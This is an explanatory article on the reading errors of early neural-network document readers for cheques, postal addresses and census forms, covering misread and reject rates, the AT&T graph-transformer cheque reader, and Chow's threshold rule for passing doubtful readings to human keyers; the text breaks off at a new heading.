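# Reading errors of early neural-network document readers in banking, the post and government forms, and their consequences

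## The machines, the tasks and the kinds of error

Neural-network document readers are machines that use a program trained on examples to turn writing on paper into computer data. Engineers trained the first practical ones on handwritten digits at the end of the 1980s. From the mid-1990s, banks used them to read cheques, and postal services and government agencies used them or similar machines to read envelopes and official forms. The readers took over part of the work of people who had typed in this information. Engineers could estimate the readers' error rates on test documents, and each user had to decide how many errors to tolerate and how much to spend on catching the rest.

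The Associated Press, in *Computers Try to Read Handwriting*, described a demonstration in early 1997 of the Remote Computer Reader, a US Postal Service machine for difficult addresses. Stanley Turk, a systems analyst, called up a test letter addressed to a fictional John Johnson on Saddle Notch Drive in Loveland, Colorado, with the ZIP code (the American postcode) 80537. The machine works from an image of the envelope and takes half a second. It first looks for the address among the stamps, postmarks and logos, then reads the street number and the ZIP code, which gives the city and state. It then retrieves every address with that number in that ZIP code from a database and compares the strokes of the handwritten street name with the names on the list.

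Srihari and Setlur explain in *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service* that when the machine reads an address successfully, the Postal Service sprays a barcode on the envelope, and every post office on the route sorts by that barcode. On Turk's letter, the first two digits of the ZIP code ran together, the writer had put a European bar through the seven, and the machine read the seven as a two. If the system had accepted 80532 and found a plausible address there, the letter would have gone toward the wrong place, with a barcode that later sorters would have followed. When the best candidates are too close to choose between, the machine gives no answer, and an operator looks at the image on a screen and types in the address.

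A *field* is one item that the machine has to get right as a whole, such as an amount, a ZIP code or an age. A *misread* is a wrong value that the machine gives and the system accepts; older engineering papers use the term "substitution error". A *reject* is a document or field that the machine passes to a person, called a *keyer*, instead of giving an answer. The *read rate* is the share of all documents or fields on which the system accepts the machine's answer, right or wrong. Postal engineers usually call it the "encode rate".

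To decide which answers to reject, the system needs a *confidence score*, a number that ranks answers by how likely they are to be right. *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems* (Wilson, Geist and colleagues, 1996), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a score between 0 and 1 that should correlate strongly with the probability of a correct answer. (OCR, optical character recognition, is the general name for machine reading.) The user sets a *threshold*, and answers that score below it go to a keyer, so a misread is a wrong answer that scored high enough to pass.

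Press reports often failed to distinguish rejects from misreads. The Associated Press tested the postal machine with 20 of its own letters. The machine sorted four, and the AP reported a 20 percent success rate. The other 16 were rejects that would have gone to keyers, which costs money but does not send letters to the wrong place.

### What a character network takes in and gives out

The best-documented early network came from AT&T Bell Laboratories, where Le Cun, Boser and colleagues described it in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989). Its input is an image of a single digit, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, with each pixel represented by a number between −1 and 1. It outputs ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the digit with the highest number is its answer. Layers of simple units connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers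 it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, squeezes the sum into a fixed range and passes the result on.

The network learned to recognise digits from labelled examples, without a written description of their shapes. The Bell Labs group had 9,298 digits from ZIP codes on real mail passing through the Buffalo, New York, post office, each labelled with the intended digit. They added some printed digits, set part of the collection aside for testing and trained the network on the rest. For a picture of a seven, the target was +1 at the output for seven and −1 at the other nine. Back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the gap between the actual output and the target, then shifts each weight slightly to narrow the gap. Thirty passes through the training pictures, together with the test, took about three days on a workstation of the time.

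The trained network produces ten numbers for any picture, even one of half a digit or a smudge, and one of the ten is always the highest. The highest number alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is right. The answer is probably safe if the output for seven, for example, is far above the output for two, but doubtful if they are nearly equal. In *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory, Denker, Gardner and colleagues judged confidence by comparing the two highest outputs in this way.

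Older readers relied much more on people to decide in advance how to tell characters apart. A designer chose features to measure, such as the ends of strokes, and a second program sorted characters by those features. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, point out that the accuracy of such a reader depended largely on the designer's choice of features, and that the designer had to start again for each new problem. This approach worked poorly on handwriting because people form the same character in different ways. Some bar their sevens, some slant their digits, and some lift the pen in the middle of a five. The group considered it "almost impossible to build an accurate recognition system entirely by hand".

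They were promoting the alternative, but NIST, which had no product to sell, got a similar result in its 1992 test of isolated handprinted characters. Wilson and colleagues report that strictly rule-based methods were uniformly less accurate than methods that used machine learning or Bayesian statistics. Neural networks shared this advantage with other methods that learned from examples.

Human design still played a part. Denker and colleagues gave their network hand-designed features, and when they gave it raw pixels instead, its error rate was at least five times as high. The 1989 network could work from pixels because its designers had built their knowledge of shapes into its connections. Each unit in the first layer covers a patch of five by five pixels, and groups of units share the same weights, so a detector for part of a stroke works equally well anywhere in the picture. Martin and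 Pittman, in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, also used no features chosen beforehand.

A character network can only classify the picture it receives, and another program must first find the right line of writing and cut it into characters. Cutting becomes unreliable when characters touch each other, touch the box around them or have gaps in them, as Keeler and Rumelhart (1992) observed in *A Self-Organizing Integrated Segmentation and Recognition Neural Net*. In another of Turk's examples, a letter to Valentine, Nebraska, the postal machine mistook a small, half-closed zero in the ZIP code for a stray ink mark. On a business cheque, the machine may pick out the wrong string of digits, such as the date or the cheque number. Some characters are ambiguous even to people. A clerk who later finds a wrong value in a record usually cannot tell which of these faults produced it.

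### Cheques, envelopes and forms

A cheque carries its amount at least twice, as the *courtesy amount* in figures and the *legal amount* in words. LeCun and colleagues built their cheque reader to read only the courtesy amount, for simplicity and speed. On personal cheques that amount is easy to find but hard to read. On business cheques it is easier to read, because they are mostly machine-printed, but harder to find, because the layout follows no standard. If the machine misreads the amount and nobody notices, the bank moves the wrong sum.

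Banks wanted the machines because staff spent a great deal of time checking amounts, and even partial automation would save a lot of that time. According to LeCun and colleagues, banks considered a machine economically viable if it could read half of the cheques with less than 1 percent error, leaving the rest to people.

A misread address puts the wrong barcode on an envelope. Denker and colleagues noted that a rejected envelope costs the post office money, but far less than one sent to the wrong destination. Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju, in *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*, add that such errors also damage the Postal Service's reputation. Keying addresses by hand was expensive too. Govindaraju (2016), in *Reading the Handwriting on the Letter*, says that 32,000 employees in 55 centres keyed 19 billion letters in 1997, although the Associated Press had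 reported 22,000 keyers. A vice president of RAF, a supplier that had worked on the handwriting software, claimed in Saldarini (1999), *Postal Service tests handwriting recognition system*, that the software had saved the Postal Service at least $90 million in its first year.

A value misread from a form, unlike one misread from a cheque or letter, may stay in the file. *KODAK IMAGELINK™ OCR Alphanumeric Handprint Module* (Shustorovich and Thrasher) describes a reader that Kodak installed at the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency in the United Kingdom, where it read vehicle registration numbers. An error could tie the paperwork to the wrong vehicle. In a census, a misread age or name enters the data used to produce the statistics. Lockheed Martin (2001), the contractor for the American system, pointed out that census figures help determine where over $100 billion of federal money goes.

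In the 1990 census, staff had to type in every handwritten answer, according to Route Fifty's *Census revs up 10,000 systems* (2000). Officials expected automation to reduce data-entry errors and the need for part-time keyers in the 2000 census, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced OCR system will capture Census 2000* (1998).

The second of those expectations matters because keyers also make mistakes. An agency that accepted a machine's misreads was exchanging one set of errors for another, so it made sense to compare the machine with tired human keyers. Wilson and colleagues also stress that the machine had to replace only the first round of typing, since people would still correct the doubtful cases. But they consider a machine whose every answer needs a human check to have no economic value. Users therefore had to accept some answers unchecked, and some of those would be wrong. Denker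 and colleagues concluded that the designer should minimise the cost of the whole operation, which means trading off rejects against misreads.

### Two ways to count misreads

A misread rate means little without its denominator. Suppose two readers, A and B, each receive 1,000 documents and make ten misreads.

| Invented example | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
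| Rejected to keyers | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 800 | 200 |
| Accepted and right | 790 | 190 |
| Accepted and wrong (misreads) | 10 | 10 |
| Read rate | 80% | 20% |
| Misreads as a share of all documents | 1% | 1% |
| Misreads as a share of accepted documents | 1.25% | 5% |

The two readers have the same error rate over all documents, but B's rate is four times as high as the other's over accepted documents. The error rate over accepted documents equals the rate over all documents divided by the read rate, so the gap between the two rates is small for a machine that reads nearly everything and large for one that rejects most documents.

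A bank that wants to know how many wrong amounts a day's cheques will produce needs the rate over all documents. *Misread rate* without qualification means this rate. Someone deciding whether to trust an accepted reading needs the rate over accepted documents.

Published error rates are sometimes a share of all items and sometimes a share of only those the machine accepts. The banks wanted half of the cheques read "with less than 1% error", which LeCun and colleagues spell out as 50 percent correct, 49 percent rejected and 1 percent wrong. That 1 percent is a share of all cheques, although the banks' wording suggests a share of those read, and it comes to about 2 percent of the accepted ones. Denker and colleagues report errors as a share of accepted digits. Their recogniser rejected 14 percent of its digits and got 1 percent of the remainder wrong, or 0.86 percent of all digits. The error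 rate among accepted answers is therefore about twice as high in the first case as in the second, though both papers give it as 1 percent. The figures also differ in what they count, since the first is for whole amounts and the second for single digits.

### From Buffalo to the 2000 census

About seven years passed between the 1989 digit network and daily use in banks. In 1995 systems integrators compared AT&T's cheque reader with other commercial products and, according to LeCun and colleagues, found it superior. NCR, which supplied cheque-reading equipment to banks, built the reader into its machines, and several American banks began using it in June 1996.

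According to Srihari and Setlur, the Postal Service also began to read handwritten addresses by machine in 1996, starting in Tampa, Florida. The software came from their research centre at the University at Buffalo. In *Becoming More Clear*, Tanton, a Lockheed Martin manager, mentions tests at 20 sites late that year and a national rollout during 1997. That rollout probably explains why Saldarini dates the launch to the weeks before Christmas 1997. Nextgov's *Census counts on Lockheed to build $49M imaging system* (1997) reported that the Census Bureau gave Lockheed Martin a $49 million contract for its reading system in March 1997. The system processed nearly 148 million forms in 2000. According to Lockheed Martin, no earlier census had used automatic recognition to read handwriting.

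It is harder to establish how far neural networks caused these systems' errors. The cheque reader had a neural network at its core, but programs with hand-written rules located the amount and proposed where to separate the characters. Kodak's reader used one network to find characters and another to classify them, and a rule-based program then made the final choice. Govindaraju identifies the crux of the postal system as a method that compares a handwritten word with a list of possible words, and he quotes a description of the system as "learning-based", which could cover several techniques. In its census announcement, Lockheed Martin mentioned only optical character and mark recognition. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that a large proportion of commercial OCR systems used neural networks, so the postal and census machines probably did too, but this evidence does not establish that a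 neural network misread Turk's seven.

Users and suppliers published read rates far more readily than misreads. The Postal Service had a financial reason to watch the read rate, because its 1999 upgrade contract, worth up to $153.8 million, included incentives for reading more handwritten mail. *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (Mayer, 1999) describes these terms. Tanton reports that the read rate for handwritten addresses rose from 2 percent in 1995 to 89 percent about a decade later. Srihari and Setlur report that the encode rate rose from 35 percent in 1996 to 90 percent in 2004, apparently for printed and handwritten mail together. A Postal Service press release promised 93 percent and yearly savings of more than $92.5 million. None of these accounts gives a misread rate. Saldarini quotes the RAF executive as saying that the technology was accurate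 30 to 40 percent of the time on handwriting, but this is almost certainly a read rate, since a machine that misread most of its letters would have been useless.

The Postal Service took misreads seriously. Lawson, one of its engineers, and his co-authors called the error rate "very crucial" and wanted a very low limit on it. They also explained that it is much harder to obtain than a read rate, because a computer can count the envelopes it has barcoded, but people with access to the postal databases have to look at the images and work out each correct answer to find the wrong barcodes.

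## How a neural-network cheque reader worked and where it failed

The Postal Service and the census contractor published little about how their machines produced an answer. But AT&T's researchers described their cheque reader step by step, so it is possible to trace a wrong amount back to the step that allowed it.

The reader works in five stages. One program finds the places on the cheque where the amount might be, and another cuts the writing there into pieces. A neural network then scores the pieces as characters. The last two stages discard strings that could not be an amount and choose the best of the rest. LeCun and colleagues wanted to avoid firm decisions at the early stages, because a later stage cannot undo them. Each stage therefore passes on many possible answers, each with a *penalty*, a number that is higher for worse answers.

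The system stores these possibilities as a *graph*, a set of points with arrows between them. Every path from the first point to the last is one possible reading of the cheque, and its total penalty is the sum of the penalties along it. The researchers called a program that turns one such graph into another a *graph transformer*, and the whole chain a *graph transformer network*. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio explained in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* (1997) that the penalties behave like negative logarithms of probabilities. Adding penalties therefore corresponds to multiplying probabilities, and a reading made up of several doubtful steps has a high total.

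This example, including the penalties given below, is invented to show how a wrong amount can get through. Someone writes a personal cheque for $86.40 with a pen that is running dry. The ink skips inside the 8, leaving a slight gap between the left and right sides of the digit. The cheque number, 1047, is printed in the corner.

### Finding the amount

The first stage uses conventional image analysis, not a neural network. It groups connected ink, measures ink density and analyses the layout, then draws rectangles around zones that may contain the amount. It gives each zone a penalty based on simple features such as position, size and proportions. On the example cheque, the zone beside the dollar sign gets a penalty of 0.2, and the cheque number gets 2.5.

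Position is a good guide to finding the amount on many personal cheques, but much less so on business cheques, where LeCun and colleagues remark that even people can have trouble finding it. The machine may instead pick the date, the cheque number or a "not to exceed" figure, which limits the sum for which the cheque is valid. Picking a "not to exceed" figure is especially hard to catch because the figure is itself an amount of money, whereas a date with slashes does not look like one once read. If the print is clear, little except the figure's position shows that it is the wrong one.

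The system often cannot identify the zone that holds the amount until it has read all the candidates, so it sends several of them to the next stage. If the correct zone is not among them, the later stages cannot find the correct amount.

People often write cents above a fraction bar, out of line with the dollars, so the locator has to combine separate zones into one amount. It may find several candidates for the cents, some above the bar and some below it. If it leaves out the right one, $86.40 becomes $86. If the system joins the digits but misses the mark between dollars and cents, the amount becomes $8,640. Norbert Klenner obtained a US patent in 1998 for separating the whole and fractional parts of a financial amount, according to VisionBib, a bibliography of computer vision.

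### Cutting the ink into pieces

The second stage looks for places to cut between characters. One of its main techniques is "hit and deflect". The program sends lines down from the top of the zone, and when a line hits ink, it follows the edge of the stroke. When the line can go no lower without crossing ink, it cuts straight through. Two zeros that touch leave a notch between them, so a line slides into the notch and separates them. The program can do the same from the bottom up.

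The program deliberately makes more cuts than it needs, to make it more likely that the right ones are among them. Each piece of ink may then be a whole character or only part of one, so the program treats both single pieces and groups of neighbouring pieces as possible characters, unless a wide gap separates the pieces in a group. It arranges these possible characters in a graph, where every path uses each piece of ink exactly once. On the example cheque, the two sides of the broken 8 are close together, so one path joins them into a single character and another keeps them apart.

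If the program finds no cut between two touching digits, the network can only read them as one character. If the program cuts through a digit, or the pen left a gap in one, the network may read that digit as two. Penalties based on the spacing of the pieces and their position on the line of writing help the program choose between different ways of dividing the digits, but they are only a first estimate.

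Other groups also had difficulty cutting the image into characters. Kornai, Mohiuddin and Connell (1995), in *An HMM-Based Legal Amount Field OCR System for Checks*, argue that this step is the most significant source of error in handwriting recognition. Their own system, for amounts in words, took vertical slices of the image at fixed intervals instead of first looking for the boundaries between characters. Palacios, Gupta and Wang (2004) still called the separation of digits in cheque amounts challenging, partly because a digit may have a piece of its neighbour's stroke attached.

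The system also has to scale the writing to a standard size before the network can read it. Scaling each piece separately would be dangerous because, as LeCun and colleagues put it, "an enlarged stray mark can look like a genuine '1.'" They instead scaled the whole amount to a fixed height. This keeps specks small, but the network then has to read characters in different sizes and vertical positions.

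### Scoring the pieces

The network in the third stage is LeNet-5, a larger descendant of the 1989 digit network. Its input is a 32-by-32-pixel picture. Like the earlier network, it starts by applying small detectors across the whole picture. LeNet-5 has six of them in its first layer. The next layer averages their results in two-by-two blocks, which halves the resolution. Another layer of detectors then combines these features into more complex ones, and a second averaging layer follows. The remaining layers use information from the whole picture.

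The averaging makes the exact position of a stroke less important. A seven has the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. The network needs the approximate positions of these features relative to each other, but their exact positions vary from writer to writer. The researchers estimated that LeNet-5 could still recognise characters when they varied in size by a factor of about two, shifted up or down by about half their height, or rotated by up to about 30 degrees.

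The layer before the output produces 84 numbers. The output layer compares them with a stylised drawing of each character, seven squares wide and twelve high, and gives the character a higher penalty the further the numbers are from its drawing. Similar characters have similar drawings, so a plain loop receives nearly the same penalty as a zero and as a capital O, and a later stage can choose whichever makes sense. In the cheque reader, the network scores 95 printable characters and a "rubbish" class for unknown symbols and badly cut pieces.

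The researchers had trouble deciding what belonged in the rubbish class, which was for non-characters. They asked whether someone labelling the training pictures should mark the right half of a cut-up 4 as a 1 or as a non-character, and whether the right half of an 8 should count as a 3. A network given only the piece has no information about what was beside it. On the example cheque, the network gives the left side of the broken 8 a penalty of 0.5 as a 1 and the right side a penalty of 0.6 as a 3. It gives the two sides together a penalty of 1.5 as an 8, because of the gap between them, and 0.9 as a capital B.

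The network also misread some correctly separated digits. In a test on 10,000 isolated digits, half written by Census Bureau employees and half by high-school students, LeNet-5 misread 82. Some were ambiguous, but people could easily read several others, and the researchers blamed writing styles that were rare in the training images. Adding 540,000 randomly distorted copies to the 60,000 original training digits reduced the error rate from 0.95 to 0.8 percent.

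An error rate of 0.8 percent for single digits means a higher rate for whole amounts. If the digits on cheques were as easy to read as those in the test, and errors occurred independently, about 4 percent of five-digit amounts would contain at least one wrong digit. That is already well above the 1 percent that banks would accept, and mistakes in finding the amount or separating its digits would add to it.

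### Keeping well-formed amounts and choosing one

The fourth stage compares the possible strings with a *grammar*, a second graph that contains every valid way of writing an amount. Le Cun and colleagues describe the comparison as moving two tokens, one through each graph. The tokens may advance only along arrows that carry the same character, so the stage keeps only strings that occur in both graphs.

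The fifth stage uses the Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for searching graphs, to find the surviving path with the lowest total penalty. At each point in the graph, the algorithm keeps only the lowest-penalty path to that point and discards the others, so the path left at the end is the best overall. Listing every string and adding up its penalties would be impractical, because six pieces of ink read as six separate characters, with 96 classes for each, already give about 780 billion combinations.

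Assuming the grammar allows amounts without cents, the main candidates on the example cheque are as follows. The character penalties include those for the cuts.

| Reading (invented example) | Penalty for the zone | Penalties for the characters | Total | Well-formed amount? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B6.40 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | No |
| 136.40 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 86.40 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | Yes |
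| 1047 (the cheque number) | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.8 | Yes |

The string B6.40 has the lowest penalty, but the grammar correctly rejects it. Of the valid amounts, $136.40 has the lowest penalty, so the system selects it instead of the correct $86.40. If the penalties are negative logarithms of probabilities, the difference of 0.4 makes the wrong amount about one and a half times as probable as the right one. Such a small difference would lower the confidence score, and a system with a strict threshold would send the cheque to a keyer. If the system accepts the answer and nobody catches the error later, the bank transfers $50 too much.

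The grammar checks only whether a string has the form of an amount, not whether it matches what the writer intended to pay. It removes many nonsensical answers, but the remaining misreads look like ordinary sums. Someone who sees only $136.40 in a file has no reason to suspect an error.

The cheque number in the last row shows how a machine could misread a business cheque. Its clearly printed characters incur a penalty of just 0.3, so only the penalty for its position prevents the machine from choosing it as the amount. If the layout were unfamiliar and the locator gave that zone a penalty of 1.0 instead of 2.5, the total would fall to 1.3 and the machine would read the cheque as $1,047, even though the network had recognised every digit correctly.

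All these errors start from ink on the cheque, because every path has to account for the marks in a zone. A person who compares $136.40 with the image can see which strokes produced the extra digit. The cheque reader could turn a speck into a 1 or mistake a limit for an amount, but it could not fill in a missing entry from context. Vision-language models, the general-purpose networks that can now transcribe whole documents, do not have this constraint. They generate text a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the text already produced as well as on the image, so they can add a plausible name, line or sum that has no counterpart on the page. A misread rate for amounts is therefore a poor guide to this newer kind of error, which can also occur where the document has no field at all.

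### What training on whole cheques added

Engineers usually trained or adjusted each part of a reader separately, then changed some settings by hand until the whole system worked well. LeCun and colleagues considered this tedious and thought it almost certainly fell short of the best result. They mainly proposed training the parts together, with the correct amount on the whole cheque as the only label, so that nobody had to mark where each character began and ended.

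In its simplest form, the method compares the best path that gives the correct amount with the best path overall. If they differ, training lowers the penalties that belong only to the correct path and raises those that belong only to the wrong one. On the example cheque, given the label $86.40, it would lower the penalty for reading the joined pieces as an 8 and raise those for reading them separately as a 1 and a 3. It would leave the penalties for the 6, the 4 and the 0 unchanged, because both paths share them. The cheque reader used a refined version that takes all the competing paths into account, including wrong ones that come close to having the lowest total penalty.

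The researchers first set up the parts separately. They chose the starting values for the locator and the cutting program by hand, and trained the network on 500,000 images of handwritten and machine-printed characters. They trained it further on characters that a program had cut from real cheques and people had labelled, and taught it to reject the results of bad cuts. They then trained a small subset of the settings on whole cheque images. They report that this last step had only a minor effect in the cheque task because it covered so few settings.

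The better evidence for joint training comes from another machine described in the same article, which read words written with an electronic pen. In a test on 881 lower-case words, training all the parts together reduced the share of wrong words from 22.5 to 17 percent without a dictionary, and from 4.6 to 3.2 percent with a dictionary of about 25,000 words. This result supports joint training but does not show how much it would have helped with cheques.

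### The tests

LeCun and colleagues tested the full system and their previous system on the same 646 business cheques, which a program had classified as machine-printed. The 1997 paper also reports a separate test on a natural mixture of business and personal cheques, but does not give the number of cheques. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| System and cheques | Correct | Misread | Rejected | Misreads as a share of accepted cheques |
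|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system, 646 business cheques | 82% | 1% | 17% | 1.2% |
| Previous system, same cheques | 68% | 1% | 31% | 1.4% |
| 1997 paper, business and personal cheques | 50% | 1% | 49% | 2.0% |

Both systems misread about one percent of the 646 cheques, but the new one rejected far fewer. Keyers would have had to deal with about 110 cheques instead of 200, a large saving in labour for a bank. One percent is only six or seven cheques, too few to reveal a small difference between the two systems' misread rates.

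The researchers attributed the improvement to a bigger network with more training data, better use of the grammar, and a new design that made it easier to try out rules and adjust settings. They did not measure these contributions separately. They considered the last more important than it might seem, so a good part of the progress came from engineers improving the parts around the network.

The lower read rate on the mixture is consistent with handwritten amounts being harder to read, but the two tests do not isolate that effect. According to the 1998 article, the software for handwritten and personal cheques came from earlier versions that used the graph method in a more restricted way. The 646-cheque result therefore does not measure performance on personal cheques, and it also excludes any business cheques that the sorting program did not classify as machine-printed. The result on the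 mixture exactly matches the banks' minimum requirement, probably because the researchers set the threshold to give 1 percent misreads and then reported how many cheques the system could read.

### Use in banks

The researchers' papers differ on how many cheques NCR's machines read after they went into service in June 1996. Le Cun and colleagues wrote in 1997 that the machines were reading millions of cheques a month at one bank. The 1998 article mentions several banks and gives the volume as millions a month in its introduction, but millions a day in its abstract and its section on the cheque reader.

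Use may have grown quickly as more banks installed the machines. The journal received the article in November 1997 and a revised version in April 1998, so the researchers may have updated the volume in some places but not in another. Neither paper gives an exact count or a misread rate from daily operation. If the machines misread 1 percent of cheques in the banks, as they did in the tests, every million cheques would have produced about 10,000 wrong amounts before any later checks.

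### The A2iA reader

A2iA, a company in Paris, developed a cheque reader that read the amount from both the figures and the words. *Bank check reading* (Anisimov, Gorski and colleagues, 1995) describes an early version for French cheques. This version combined strokes into letters and letters into words. Like the AT&T system, it delayed firm decisions. Its intermediate stages passed on probabilities, and it chose a single answer only when it recognised the final amount. Where possible, it applied several different methods to the same task.

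Neural networks were probably among those methods. Two of the developers, Stefan Knerr and David Price, had published neural-network classifiers, and the 1995 paper cites that work. In 1998, Knerr, Price and two colleagues published a method for reading amounts in words based on hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences. A2iA does not name the engine in its summaries of the commercial product, so the product's misreads are best treated as errors of a mixed system.

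By 1999 the company had versions for France, the United Kingdom and the United States, each with its own training data. *A2iA Check Reader* (Gorski, Anisimov and colleagues, 1999) gives a recognition rate of 80 to 90 percent, but an acceptance rate of only 60 to 75 percent in production, with misreads close to 1 percent. If the recognition rate is the share of cheques on which the machine's best answer is right, that answer was wrong on 10 to 20 percent of them. To keep misreads near 1 percent, the system had to reject many correct answers as well. For example, with 80 percent recognised and 60 percent accepted, about 21 percent of all cheques would have gone to keyers although the machine had read them correctly.

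Use of the product grew quickly. *Industrial bank check processing* (Gorski, Anisimov and Augustin, 2001) reports that more than 100 large sites in five countries used it for over 10 million documents a day, including deposit slips and money orders as well as cheques. The average read rate ranged from 65 to 85 percent, and the misread rate was 1 percent, which the developers said matched a human operator's. That misread rate is higher than the AT&T system's on mixed cheques, but the documents and countries differed, so the figures do not show which reader was better.

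The summary of the 2001 article does not specify whether the 1 percent is a share of all documents or only of those the machine accepted. At 10 million documents a day, there would be 100,000 misreads a day if it is a share of all documents, or between 65,000 and 85,000, depending on the read rate, if it is a share of accepted documents. These estimates count wrong machine readings before any later check and assume that the company's average applied across all its sites.

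People typing in all 10 million documents with an error rate of 1 percent would also make 100,000 mistakes. With the machine, they still have to type in the 15 to 35 percent that it rejects, and at the same error rate they would add 15,000 to 35,000 mistakes. If the machine's 1 percent refers to accepted documents, the total is again 100,000. If it refers to all documents, the total is between 115,000 and 135,000. Both totals may be too low, since the rejected documents probably include the worst handwriting, on which people are likely to make more mistakes than usual.

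## How a reader decided when to hand a document to a person

A misread rate of about 1 percent, such as AT&T and A2iA reported, depends partly on where the user sets the threshold. The best setting follows from the costs of misreads and rejects, a relation C. K. Chow worked out long before neural networks read cheques. Chow (1957) treated character reading as a problem in statistical decision theory. He gave a weight to each kind of error, to rejection and to correct reading, and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. In 1970 he published a general account of the trade-off between errors and rejects.

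### Chow's rule

In the simplest case, a correct reading costs nothing, a reject costs *r* and a misread costs *m*. Highleyman (1962) describes this case and assumes that a misread costs more than a reject. Otherwise, there would be no reason to reject anything.

Suppose the machine's best answer has a probability *p* of being right. If the system rejects the document, the cost is *r*. If it accepts the answer, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that the answer is wrong, so the average cost is (1 − *p*) × *m*. Accepting is cheaper when

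(1 − *p*) × *m* < *r*

which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − *r*/*m*

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a bank that knows a misread costs as much as 100 keyings can set the threshold without knowing what either one costs.

Suppose that keying an amount costs 5 cents at each of two banks, but a misread costs the first bank $5 and the second $1. The first bank's threshold for accepting the machine's reading is then a 0.99 probability of being right, and the second's is 0.95. If a reading has a 0.97 probability of being right, accepting it costs the first bank 15 cents on average, so that bank should send the cheque to a keyer. Accepting it costs the second bank 3 cents on average, which is less than the cost of keying, so that bank should accept the reading.

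The rule also gives the best trade-off between errors and rejects. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) explains that the rule rejects the answers most likely to be wrong. For a given number of rejects, no other selection leaves fewer misreads on average. This holds only if the probabilities are known exactly, and a neural network does not supply them directly.

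### Turning network outputs into probabilities

The 1989 digit network was trained with targets of +1 and −1. Its outputs were not probabilities, which cannot be negative and must add up to one across the ten digits. Denker and LeCun point out in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions* that changing the targets to 1 and 0 would not solve the problem, because the trained network's outputs still might not add up to one. An engineer can shift and rescale the ten outputs until they do, but different ways of doing this give different probabilities. Denker and LeCun also tried building such a transformation into the network during training and ran into "numerous difficulties".

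They instead collected statistics on the finished network by recording its outputs for a third set of labelled digits, the *calibration set*, which was separate from the training and test digits. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 calibration digits produced outputs close to those for a new image, and 970 were sevens. The new image then has about a 0.97 probability of being a seven. Using training digits would make the network look more reliable than it is, because its weights were adjusted to fit them.

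The researchers plotted the outputs for pairs of digits. Zeros and ones formed separate clusters, with only a small region between them where the system should reject the input. Threes and fives were much harder to separate. The earlier method judged confidence only by the gap between the two highest outputs, which is a weakness because a gap that is safe for one pair of digits can be doubtful for another.

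Denker and LeCun also allowed for a second source of doubt. A limited training set does not fix the weights exactly, since many slightly different sets of weights would fit it about equally well, and each would give slightly different outputs for a new image. The researchers estimated the resulting variance of each output *j* by adding up a contribution from every weight *i*:

σ*ⱼ*² = Σ*ᵢ* γ*ⱼᵢ*² / (β*hᵢ*)

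Here γ*ⱼᵢ* is the sensitivity of the output to the weight, *hᵢ* measures how sharply the training error curves upward as the weight moves away from its best value, and β is the overall confidence in the training data. A weight adds a lot of uncertainty if the output depends strongly on it but the training examples hardly constrain it. The method then treats each image's output as a blurred region instead of a point. The calibration digits whose regions overlap most with the new image's region count most towards that image's probability.

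With some drastic approximations, this reduces to a version of *softmax*, a formula that takes the exponential of each output and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The results are positive and add up to one. In Denker and LeCun's version, each digit has its own scale, which depends on how widely the outputs for that digit spread. Their paper supports the reasoning, but it gives no read or misread rates, so it does not show how many misreads the method would prevent.

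### Confidence in a whole amount

A cheque reader needs a probability for the whole amount, and the total penalty of the best path is a poor substitute. A long amount collects more penalties than a short one, and bad handwriting raises the penalties of both right and wrong answers. LeCun and colleagues considered it meaningless to compare raw penalties between cheques when deciding which answer to trust. Their reader instead compared the chosen answer with all the permitted answers for the same cheque.

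If each penalty is the negative logarithm of a probability, raising *e* to the power of minus the penalty gives a relative weight. The confidence score is the chosen answer's weight divided by the total weight of all permitted answers. The invented examples below have one path per answer.

| Penalties of the permitted answers | Weights | Sum | Confidence in the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.5, 4.0 | 0.368, 0.223, 0.018 | 0.609 | 0.60 |
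| 1.0, 5.0, 7.0 | 0.368, 0.007, 0.001 | 0.376 | 0.98 |

The best answer has the same penalty on both cheques, but on the first cheque another answer has a penalty almost as low. If keying costs $0.05, both of the banks above should send the first cheque to a keyer. The second should go to a keyer if a misread costs $5 but not if it costs $1. On the cheque with the broken 8, the permitted answers had penalties of 1.8, 2.2 and 2.8, which gives the wrong amount of $136.40 a confidence of 0.49, low enough that both banks would have caught the error.

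Several paths may lead to the same amount, for example when the program can cut between two digits in slightly different places. The weights of all these paths then count towards that amount. As *Image Segmentation and Recognition* explains, it is harder to find the amount with the best sum of weights than the one with the best single path. The practical solution is to find one or two leading candidates with the Viterbi algorithm and then calculate their exact sums. The AT&T reader calculated the sum for the Viterbi answer from the graph it had already built. Its training on whole cheques used the same calculation with the correct amount in place of the chosen one, and so directly raised the confidence in correct amounts.

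The score measures only how much better the chosen answer is than the others still on the list, so it can be high even when all of them are wrong. Penalties of 11.0, 15.0 and 17.0 also give a confidence of 0.98, although all three answers fit the ink badly. If the locator misses the real amount and the cheque number is the only permitted string left, the cheque number gets a confidence of 1.

### Training the network to refuse non-characters

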